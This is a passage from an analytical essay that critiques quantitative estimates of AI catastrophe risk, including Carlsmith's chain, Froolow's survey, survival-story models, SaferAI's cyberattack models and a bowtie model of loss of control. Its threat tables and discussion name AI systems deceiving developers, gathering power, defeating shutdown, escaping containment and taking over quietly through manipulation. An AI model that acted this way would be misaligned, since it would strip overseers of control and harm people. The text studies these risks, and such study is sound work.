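The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) turned Carlsmith's chain into an interactive web model. Users set six sliders and compare the resulting probability with those of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose median is about 9%. Users can also blend the chain's result with "outside views", such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true, using weights they choose. Someone who gives equal weight to a 10% estimate from the chain and a 1% outside view gets 5.5%, but there are no data to determine whether equal weights are appropriate.

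A workshop on the model found problems with the stages themselves. AI systems that took over quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, might never cause a separate trillion-dollar disaster. Even if safe systems are hard to build, a careful developer might use one for defence while a reckless competitor deploys an unsafe one. Anyone estimating the probabilities of the later stages has to average over these different situations.

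MTAIR also lets users replace each of the six probabilities with a range. When they widen the ranges around Carlsmith's numbers, the median total falls from 5% to about 0.75%, even without new evidence that AI is safer. The median falls because a single very low probability makes the whole product small, and no other probability can exceed 100% to offset it. The mean hardly moves because, if the uncertainties are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, however wide the ranges are.

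Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and asked for the probability of each stage in the chain, assuming that somebody invents human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers for each stage gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Froolow then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each stage. The geometric mean of these forecasts was only 1.6%. About half of them were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or higher.

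Froolow's conclusion from this, that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think, does not follow. If half of 1,000 planets had a 20% risk of catastrophe and half had a 0.2% risk, the geometric mean of the two risks would be 2%, which would imply 20 catastrophes. But we should expect 100 catastrophes in the first group and 1 in the second, so a person who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on faces a 10.1% risk. This arithmetic mean is the relevant number for deciding how much a safeguard is worth.

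The spread still matters for research, because a test that showed whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world would be very valuable. Froolow also makes this point, and suggests studying whether people could contain an AI system that tried to seize power, since answers to that question best separate the high-risk forecasts from the low-risk ones.

Drawing each stage from a different respondent also breaks any link between the stages. In the example of the deceptive systems, Froolow's method would mix the 90% and 30% figures freely, giving a median forecast of 2% and a mean of 4.7%, when the true risk is 26.6%. Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when stages are correlated.

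### Changing the order of events

Carlsmith's chain does not model when each stage happens. Catastrophe follows if every stage happens, and the model leaves out the possibility that researchers find a complete solution to alignment along the way. In a second essay, Froolow turned the chain into a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, and unrelated disasters such as a nuclear war. The simulation draws dates from the survey, runs thousands of times and records which event comes first in each run.

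An ordinary chain with the survey's answers gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, while the model of a race between alignment and catastrophe gave 6.7%. The essays process the survey differently, so the 9.8% is not comparable with the earlier 18.7%. Froolow kept the stage probabilities at fixed values so that only the new structure could cause the drop. In the survey, the median date for an AI catastrophe was 2054 to 2057 and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only those medians, alignment always arrives too late, but about a fifth of respondents expected it to come first.

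Part of the fall in probability is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from other disasters happening first. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero. Respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution when they estimated the probability that AI would disempower humanity, in which case the model counts that possibility twice.

Other structural changes would push the estimate up. Froolow points out that the ordinary chain implicitly considers only one dangerous AI system. If ten systems each carried an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 40%. Carlsmith's fourth premise refers to "some" systems collectively, so multiplying his 5% by the number of systems would misread it. But the example shows that the estimate depends heavily on whether the stages describe one system or all of them. The race result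 is good evidence that structural uncertainty matters in these models, but much weaker evidence that the true risk is about a third lower.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
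- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any systems that do want to destroy humanity.

The four stories act like slices in the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each slice is a layer of protection with holes in it and an accident happens only if something passes through every slice. To estimate the risk, Cappelen and his coauthors multiply the probability that each layer fails, assuming that the earlier layers have failed. They illustrate the method with several imaginary forecasters:

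| Forecaster | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

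The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on how likely each layer is to fail. Multiplied over four layers, their estimates of the risk of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. These totals cannot be compared with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years rather than to 2070, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

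They argue that the risk is at least 5%, because every survival story faces serious obstacles. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country would have reasons to keep developing AI. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, since small risks add up and old safety methods may not work on new capabilities. They calculate that even someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75%, if the plateaus fail, to keep the risk below 5%.

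If two layers each have a 50% chance of working, there is a 75% chance that at least one works. A forecaster who gives each of the four layers a 53% chance gets a risk just under 5%. The arguments about obstacles may well justify chances lower than 53%, but the multiplication alone does not show that putting the risk below 5% is unreasonable.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) objects that the layers overlap. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI systems, which works only if those systems are aligned. Suppose oversight has a 50% chance of success, and half of that chance comes from methods that need aligned AI. If alignment has failed, oversight's chance drops to 25%, and the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If other oversight methods need a successful research ban, and the three types of method are equally likely, the risk rises to 10.4%.

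Grossi recognises that the formula in *AI Survival Stories* already uses the chance that oversight fails given that alignment has failed, so his objection is to careless inputs. His figures also depend on how he divides up oversight. If one of three equally likely methods needed aligned AI and the other two needed neither alignment nor a ban, the same reasoning would give 8.3%. His example makes it plausible that 50% is too generous for the last layer, but it can't show what the right figure is.

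Feedback between layers is harder to fit into the model. Grossi imagines an accident that leads governments to attempt a ban. The attempt cuts funding for AI research, but AI still eventually becomes powerful, mainly by improving itself. Researchers would then understand the system less well, and oversight would be more likely to fail. The model treats a failed attempt the same as no attempt, although a government considering a ban would need to know the difference. Adding a separate branch for a failed attempt would fix this particular gap.

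Grossi also asks what happens if the list of survival stories is incomplete. Adding one unknown story with a 50% chance of success halves the moderate optimist's risk to about 3.1%, and adding four such stories instead reduces it to 0.4%. Nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, so he doubts that the total can have a meaningful value or even a range. A forecaster can still be less pessimistic than Grossi about estimating the risk, since it would be remarkable to have overlooked four independent ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of success. But any total from the model depends on how complete the list is.

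### Does splitting the argument bias the answer?

Some critics think that Carlsmith's method tends to produce low numbers whether or not the risk is low, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. An analyst lists many stages, hesitates to put any of them close to 100%, and ends up with a small product. If six stages each have a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%, but an analyst who gives each one 80% gets 26%. The analyst may also forget that the probability of each later stage should assume the earlier ones have happened, or overlook routes to catastrophe that skip a stage.

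In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, a critic named Rob argued that a 5% risk implies about 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. It seemed to him that the catastrophe would happen unless something surprising prevented it, and he suspected that the multiple-stage fallacy explained much of the disagreement. Another commenter worried that a chain of six uncertain steps is harder to scrutinise than a single simple argument.

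Carlsmith replied that not breaking a claim into stages is also risky because it can hide how many things would have to go wrong. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and also in negative form. He also noted that almost any catastrophe of this kind would involve power-seeking that does great damage and disempowers humanity, so few routes could skip the last three stages. He thought gaps were more likely in the premises about incentives and difficulty. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity or deploy one by accident.

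He doubted that such routes made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, a chain total of 5% would correspond to a full risk of 10%. His reply gives a good reason to think that missing routes do not raise the estimate tenfold, but they could still double it.

A forecaster in the same discussion defended splitting from experience. People often overestimate the chance of a dramatic event, such as a war after a border clash, and considering each step brings their estimates down to a more accurate level. That experience comes from questions with fewer steps and known outcomes, however, so it may not carry over to AI catastrophe. (How forecasters make and score such estimates is a separate problem.)

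The researcher Nate Soares objects that Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, whereas Soares thinks catastrophe is the default and many things must go right to avoid it. Eli, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He would prefer to ask how humanity can reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and suspects that asking how to avoid catastrophe makes risk estimates too low.

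The estimate can depend heavily on whether the model lists requirements for catastrophe or for survival. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 26%, but if survival requires six things to go right, each with the same chance, the risk is 74%. The results differ because the two lists make different assumptions about what can happen. A list of requirements for catastrophe may leave out unexpected ways to fail, and a list of requirements for survival may leave out the possibility of muddling through without a plan. Rewording Carlsmith's premises as negatives would not have this effect, because a person with consistent beliefs would give each negative statement the remaining probability and reach the same total.

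Froolow's survey offers a little evidence on the size of the bias, because it also asked respondents directly for the overall probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The average answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the stage averages. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Both gaps are in the direction Rob would predict, but they are far too small to explain disagreements of a factor of ten or more. However, the same people answered both kinds of question and may have tried to keep their answers consistent. A better test would randomly assign people to estimate the total directly, in three stages or in six. Even that would only measure how the format changes people's answers, since nobody knows the true probability to compare them with.

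## Quantitative models of cyberattack and loss of control

Carlsmith and Froolow had no record of AI takeovers to work from, so every probability in their chains came from somebody's judgement. Modellers of AI-assisted cyberattack can start from the counts that police forces, insurers and security firms keep of some of the attacks on companies and some of the losses. They can then use judgement mainly to estimate the difference AI makes.

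SaferAI, a research organisation, published a method for modelling AI risks quantitatively in December 2025, along with nine models that use it. It started with cyberattack partly because AI was already raising the risk there. SaferAI intends the method to work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as well, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattack.

### From a scenario to a yearly figure

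Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide risk modelling into six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The first is to choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their lists for cyberattack give 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those that are already common or where they expect AI to help attackers most.

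Modelers next split each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. They usually split the probability of success further, into a probability for each step of the attack. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and the answers show where attacks tend to fail, but a list of specific attack routes will leave some out. An expert who instead estimates the overall chance that a hostile state could get into a network can draw on everything they know about such attacks.

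The third step is to set a baseline, the value each quantity would have if attackers got no useful help from AI. Analysts take these values from crime statistics and past cases, and a specialist reviews them. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than honest mistakes.

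Fourth, the analysts choose indicators of what an AI system can do. They mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and prefer ones that the best systems cannot yet complete. Fifth, they ask experts to estimate how the four quantities would change with benchmark results. The experts imagine that attackers have an AI system that can reliably do every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimate, for example, how many attackers there would then be. They do this for about five levels of difficulty. This step relies on judgement because no data directly link benchmark scores to real attacks.

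Finally, the analysts combine everything. An invented example shows why small changes matter at this stage:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker in a year | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | × 1.1 |
| Expected damage in a year | $10 million | $31.7 million | × 3.2 |

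The total more than triples even though no single quantity doubles. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts overestimate each of the four "with AI" figures by 20%, the total is about twice as high as it should be.

Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and the analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation on the resulting distributions. Every run takes all its inputs from one expert, which preserves correlations between that expert's estimates, such as a pessimist's tendency to give high figures throughout. Froolow's artificial forecasts lost these correlations because they used a different respondent for each stage.

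### Ransomware against small companies

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing weapons designs. It gives one baseline in full, in which a gang of about ten experienced criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom. The most likely values are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds and $0.8 million of damage per success, which multiply to about $102 million of damage a year.

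That total is lower than the average the model implies, because some of the ranges are lopsided. The number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40. The simulation uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Even if 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the mean would be 13.5 gangs, which alone would raise the total to $138 million. Murray and colleagues note that they calculated the $102 million by simple multiplication, not by running the simulation.

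The baseline also involves a good deal of judgement. To count the gangs, the analysts estimate that about 700 groups rent ransomware from larger operators, assume that about 200 of these are gangs of ten, and narrow the number again to fit the scenario. Their figures imply that each gang earns about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. As a check, they calculate that if everyone in the business earned a similar amount per person, worldwide ransoms would be about $600 million a year, and compare this with the 2024 total of $813 million reported by a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments.

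This is a useful check on income per criminal, but it tests little of the rest of the model. The number of gangs in the scenario cancels out of the calculation, so the result would be the same with 5 gangs or 50. The check also covers only ransoms, while about 80% of the damage in the model is the victims' cost of recovering from the attack.

The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the estimated probabilities of each step in the attack, because the attack succeeds only if every step does. The analysts take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. Experts estimate each step's probability assuming that the previous step succeeded. Multiplying these estimates is valid if attackers cannot reach a step without completing all the earlier ones, but Murray and colleagues say that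 their steps need not follow the order of a real attack.

If the steps are not a strict sequence, conditioning each step only on the one before it can miss part of what they have in common. In the earlier example of the deceptive AI systems, this method gives 14.2%, about half the true probability of 26.6%. Tying the steps to benchmarks accounts for one shared cause, the skill of the attackers' AI, but not for others, such as a company's carelessness about every kind of security.

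### Adding AI to the model

Two benchmarks measure AI skill in all nine models. Cybench consists of about 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people were paid to find. Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with the best AI systems of autumn 2025 and with a hypothetical system that can reliably do all the tasks in both benchmarks. They call the 2025 level "state of the art", but it now describes an earlier generation of systems.

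Placing a real system on this scale is awkward because AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. In the best BountyBench result available to the analysts, a system had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They add these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the sum past 113, so they treat the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The real system had solved only two of those 14, along with three harder tasks.

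The study also seems to contain an error here. Its nine human experts gave estimates for only some of the tasks, so the analysts use the hardest of these that is easier than the 14th-ranked task. They pick one that the text ranks 13th and the table ranks 16th. If the table is right, they should have picked a much easier task, ranked 3rd, and the human estimate for 2025 systems describes a more capable AI than they intended. Publishing the workings in an appendix lets readers find such errors.

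The human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the figures come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five different security specialists. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. Some of the language model's estimates for that scenario are below, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in brackets:

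| | No AI | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that can do both benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Chance of encrypting the data beyond recovery | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
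| Cost of recovery | $0.65m ($0.3–1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28–1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38–1.53m) |

The most likely values move only a little and the ranges overlap almost completely, but AI could still make a difference. Someone who doesn't know whether there are 5 gangs or 40 could still be confident that AI will increase their number by a fifth. The method collects estimates of the number of gangs at each level of AI, not of the percentage increase, so it can't record that confidence.

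The published ranges for the overall increase come from dividing the uncertain risk with AI by a single average figure for the risk without it. They therefore leave out uncertainty about the baseline and are not ranges for the effect of AI itself. It would be cleaner to ask experts directly for the increase in each quantity.

### Which attacks get worse, and why

With the AI of autumn 2025, expected damage rises in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase is in the scenario where amateurs send fraudulent emails. The rationale generated by the language model was that AI can already write personalised messages and gather information about victims. With AI that can complete both benchmarks, the estimates are much higher still.

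In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, expected damage falls. The language model's explanation was that AI tools of that generation could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause in the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. For example, a baseline with a most likely number of 10 attackers and limits of 1 and 40 has a mean of 13.5. If the language model raises the most likely number to 11 but gives limits of 5 and 17, the mean drops to 11 and expected damage falls by almost a fifth.

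The analysts split each increase between the four quantities in proportion to the logarithms of their multipliers. Logarithms suit this because they turn a product into a sum. In the invented example above, this assigns 41% of the increase to the higher chance of success, 35% to extra attempts, 16% to extra attackers and 8% to greater damage. In the nine real models, no quantity is consistently the most important. The number of attempts is never the largest contributor, and the explanations the language model generated for this include the risk of getting caught and a lack of equipment.

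AI helps attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage, although this varies a lot between scenarios. The analysts also built two pairs of models to see whether AI lets attackers move up to larger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. In attacks on power companies, AI drew more attackers towards large companies, but successful attacks grew faster against small ones.

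Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but suggest that comparisons between scenarios and between steps could help set priorities. The two falling scenarios are a reason for caution here too, because if the shape of the estimator's ranges can reverse the direction of a result, it can also change a ranking. Findings that rest on a clear mechanism, such as AI writing better fraudulent emails, deserve more trust than those that rest on small differences between averages.

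### Average years and bad years

Murray and colleagues want to support claims of the form "there is an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", but their simulation does not quite produce that probability. Each run draws one set of inputs and calculates the average annual damage they imply, so the spread between runs reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average. It does not include random variation in damage from year to year.

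Expected annual damage is a good guide to actual damage for common crimes, because with more than a hundred successful attacks a year, the total stays fairly close to the average. It is a poor guide for rare disasters. Suppose an attack on a large power company would cost $2 billion and has a 5% chance of happening in any year, though experts think the chance could be anywhere from 2.5% to 10%. The expected damage is $100 million a year, with a range from $50 million to $200 million. But the damage in any actual year will fall outside that range, because it will be either nothing or $2 billion.

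Both papers acknowledge that the method handles extreme events badly and recommend modelling them separately. Decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, as Murray and colleagues note, and a government worried about catastrophe certainly would.

The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody carries out today. If the baseline number of attackers is zero, multiplying it by AI's effect still gives zero, so experts have to invent an absolute number. The data are therefore best for familiar crimes and weakest for the attacks that would matter most for catastrophic risk.

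### When attackers and defenders respond

Like the power plant formula, the nine models do not link the number of people who attempt attacks to how often attacks succeed, and they have no term for defenders who adapt. In the invented example, AI raises the average damage per attempt by 76%, and if criminals' profits rise by a similar amount, many more than 120 may attempt attacks. Murray and colleagues leave defenders' responses out of their first models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That seems reasonable for the first few months after a new system appears, but less so for a forecast several years ahead.

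Feedback between attacks and defences is hard to add because the models are Bayesian networks, in which the arrows between variables can't form a loop. The usual solution is to give every variable a separate copy for each period, so that this year's attacks affect next year's defences, which in turn affect next year's attacks. But experts would then have to estimate the strength of every new link. Murray and colleagues chose a fixed network covering one year because data are scarce.

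Leaving out the response can affect policy decisions, because one proposed use of these models is to help regulators set a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk at which a rule requires action. Aviation already has such limits. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of $15 million a year for the attack in the invented example. The figure of $31.7 million assumes that every attacker has full access to the AI system, as all nine models do. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a term for the probability that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards. If that probability is a, expected damage is $10 million plus a times the extra damage from AI, and the regulator can work out how many attackers the safeguards have to stop:

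| If AI becomes fully available | Expected damage in a year | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody responds | $31.7 million | 77% |
| Defenders halve the chance of success | $15.8 million | 14% |
| Higher profits double the number of attackers | $63.4 million | 91% |

A developer whose safeguards stop 80% of attackers would meet the limit in the first two cases and break it in the third. To choose between these rows, the regulator would need evidence on how criminals and companies have responded to past changes, not more precise estimates of the original four quantities.

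The regulator would also need to know how much of the total risk the scenario represents. Murray and colleagues often narrowed a scenario to make it easier to estimate, so adding up the estimates from their nine models would not give the worldwide cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Some researchers instead measure the resources an attacker needs. According to Murray and colleagues, a 2025 framework by Rodriguez and colleagues draws on more than 12,000 real incidents in which people used AI in cyberattacks. Experts identify the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and the researchers then measure how much AI reduces the resources those steps require. This is closer to how criminals decide whether an attack is worthwhile, so it could help establish the missing link between profit and the number of attackers. However, it does not produce the estimate of harm that a limit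 on expected damage requires. Murray and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

### A bowtie model of loss of control

A preprint from June 2026 applies similar tools to the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, which joins a fault tree to an event tree. The unwanted event is the knot in the middle, with the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on each side may stop the sequence.

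Each threat has a starting probability, and each barrier has a probability of failing when it is needed. Multiplying these along a path gives the probability that the threat leads to loss of control:

| Threat | Starting probability | Probability that each barrier fails | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| AI gathers power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
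| AI deceives its developers | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
| People turn AI into a weapon | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

The barriers include isolated environments for AI systems, limits on computing power, safety training and monitoring, shutdown mechanisms, and international agreements. The six results add up to 12.4%. The preprint gives every input a range, runs 1,000 Monte Carlo simulations and reports a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

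That interval is narrow for a question on which experts disagree so widely. Setting every input to the low end of its range gives 4%, and setting every input to the high end gives 30%. The simulation almost never gets near these extremes, however many times it is run, because it draws each input independently, so high draws for some barriers cancel out low draws for others. If the inputs are uncertain for a common reason, such as not knowing how capable future AI will be, they should move together and the interval should be much wider.

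The barriers could also fail together. An AI system that is good at deception might get past both safety training and monitoring. In the extreme case, all the barriers on each path fail whenever the strongest one does, and the total rises from 12% to about 38%. The total also depends on how many barriers the analyst lists. If every path had one more independent barrier with a 50% chance of failing, the total would halve. Misuse has the lowest starting probability but contributes more than most of the other threats because its path has only two barriers.

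The model's inputs come from published writings on AI risk, but few of these contain the required numbers. The table of inputs often marks a range as inferred, with no direct quotation to support it. For example, the 50–70% failure range for containment draws on online accounts of a role-playing game in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The 45% failure rate for alignment techniques draws partly on Carlsmith's 40% probability that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, which is a different quantity from the chance that a safety technique fails.

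Other inputs are based on estimates of the quantity the model is meant to calculate. The preprint derives its 18% starting probability for AI that gathers power from a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% risk of extinction. It then reports that its result agrees with expert surveys. Since such surveys helped to set the inputs, the agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right.

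The preprint also tests which inputs matter most. Varying the six starting probabilities together moves the total between 8.2% and 17.9%, a wider range than the 90% interval. Among the barriers tested, alignment techniques have the largest effect, about 10% of the total in either direction. This is mainly because they appear on three of the six paths, while access controls, which have the smallest effect, appear on one. Limits on computing power also appear on three paths, but the preprint does not test them. The same calculation gives them an effect of 11% to 12%, which would have ranked them above alignment techniques.

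On the right-hand side of the bowtie, the preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and suggests that measures taken afterwards would limit the damage in most cases. Treating 1.85 as the severity if control is lost appears to be a mistake, because the preprint's formula already includes the probability of losing control in the score. Removing that probability gives a score of about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds together six consequences that can happen at the same time. The model therefore does not support the claim that the damage would be limited.

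The bowtie clearly shows which safeguards people have proposed against which threats, and someone with better data could reuse it. But the 12.8% estimate summarizes existing opinions under an assumption of independence. It adds very little to them, and its narrow interval makes them look more settled than they are.

### Estimates in bands

When inputs are this uncertain, analysts can use broad bands instead of precise numbers, as Wisakanto and colleagues do for likelihood and severity. According to Murray and colleagues, the bands span orders of magnitude, severity ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a matrix combines likelihood and severity into one of ten risk levels. Analysts identify hazards by examining an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its environment allows it to do, then trace how each hazard could lead to harm. Murray and colleagues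 consider this approach systematic but warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Probability bands avoid the false precision of an interval from 11.3% to 14.4%, but multiplying them compounds their uncertainty. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 10–100% chance of existing, misuse has a 1–10% chance if it does, and harm has a 10–100% chance if misuse happens. The product could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, a thousandfold range. Multiplying the middle values instead would give a single figure that is just as uncertain but doesn't show it.

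Bands can also hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. If one band runs from $10 million to $100 million, the increase from $10 million to $31.7 million in the invented example stays within it, while a rise from $9 million to $11 million moves the risk up a level. Bands are too coarse for ransomware, where a regulator might want to know whether a safeguard halves the damage. Using them for loss of control sacrifices little precision, because the inputs are opinions that differ by factors of ten or more.

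## Where the probabilities come from

Most inputs to these models begin as somebody's opinion, and some ways of collecting opinions are better than others. In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox compared methods ranging from one person's guess to surveys, fault trees and large simulations. They found no single best method. Their main criticism was that existential risk researchers keep quoting figures from poor versions of a method when better versions exist. One much-quoted figure, a 5% chance that superintelligent AI causes human extinction by 2100, is the median answer from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford.

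Seth Baum replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020). He reexamined the ten methods in the review and found that easier methods tend to give worse results. He also pointed out that the probability of a terrible event is not the probability of an existential catastrophe, because survivors might rebuild. Since only some decisions depend on the probability, he wanted analysts to start from a real decision. Beard, Rowe and Fox broadly agreed, but thought researchers could make some improvements with little effort.

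### Asking in rounds

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes an estimate with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the arguments for high and low values, and the experts then revise their estimates. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative expert to dominate. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) states that a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

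SaferAI used a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). As Murray and colleagues describe it, the experts make individual estimates, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. If one expert is 60% sure of a range and another is 90% sure of the same range, the analysts can treat the two answers differently.

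Agreement after discussion is weak evidence of accuracy. If one expert says 10%, another says 30% and both settle on 20%, they may have exchanged useful facts or simply compromised.

### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model decides how much each expert's opinion should count by using "seed" questions, whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is as likely to exceed as to fall below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, about nine of the true answers to ten seed questions should fall between the low and high values, split evenly around the middle value.

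Here are two invented experts who answered ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100, with every range centred on 50 for simplicity:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width of each range | 40 | 20 |
| True answers below the range | 0 | 2 |
| In the lower half of the range | 5 | 3 |
| In the upper half of the range | 4 | 3 |
| Above the range | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
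| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 76% | 24% |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, let s be the share of true answers that fell in each of the four positions and p the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The mismatch is

D = 2 × (number of questions) × Σ s × ln(s/p).

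For expert B, D is 6.2. Chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about 10% of the time, according to a standard chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom.

The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. It is Σ p × ln(p/r), where r is the share of the scale that each of the four positions covers. An expert who spread the probability evenly over the scale would score zero.

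If A puts the chance of some event at 10% and B puts it at 30%, the weighted average is 15%, compared with 20% if both count equally. Analysts commonly give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below 0.05, however precise their answers are. B's score would have been far below that if B's ranges had contained only four of the ten answers.

With only ten questions, though, one answer can change an expert's weight a lot. If one of the answers that fell below B's ranges had landed in the lower half of the range, B's calibration score would have been 0.31 and B's weight would have doubled to 49%. Weighting also makes little difference when the experts who do well on the test hold much the same views as the others. A 2019 study led by Jonathan Bamber used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. Lorenz and Fritz find that, for 2050 under high warming,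 the study's weighted median is close to the median with equal weights.

For AI catastrophe, the harder problem is finding suitable seed questions. Glaciologists can test each other on measured ice loss. Analysts could ask AI experts to predict AI systems' scores on next year's tests, but experts who predict these well may have no special insight into whether people would lose control of a much more capable system.

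### The 2022 tournament

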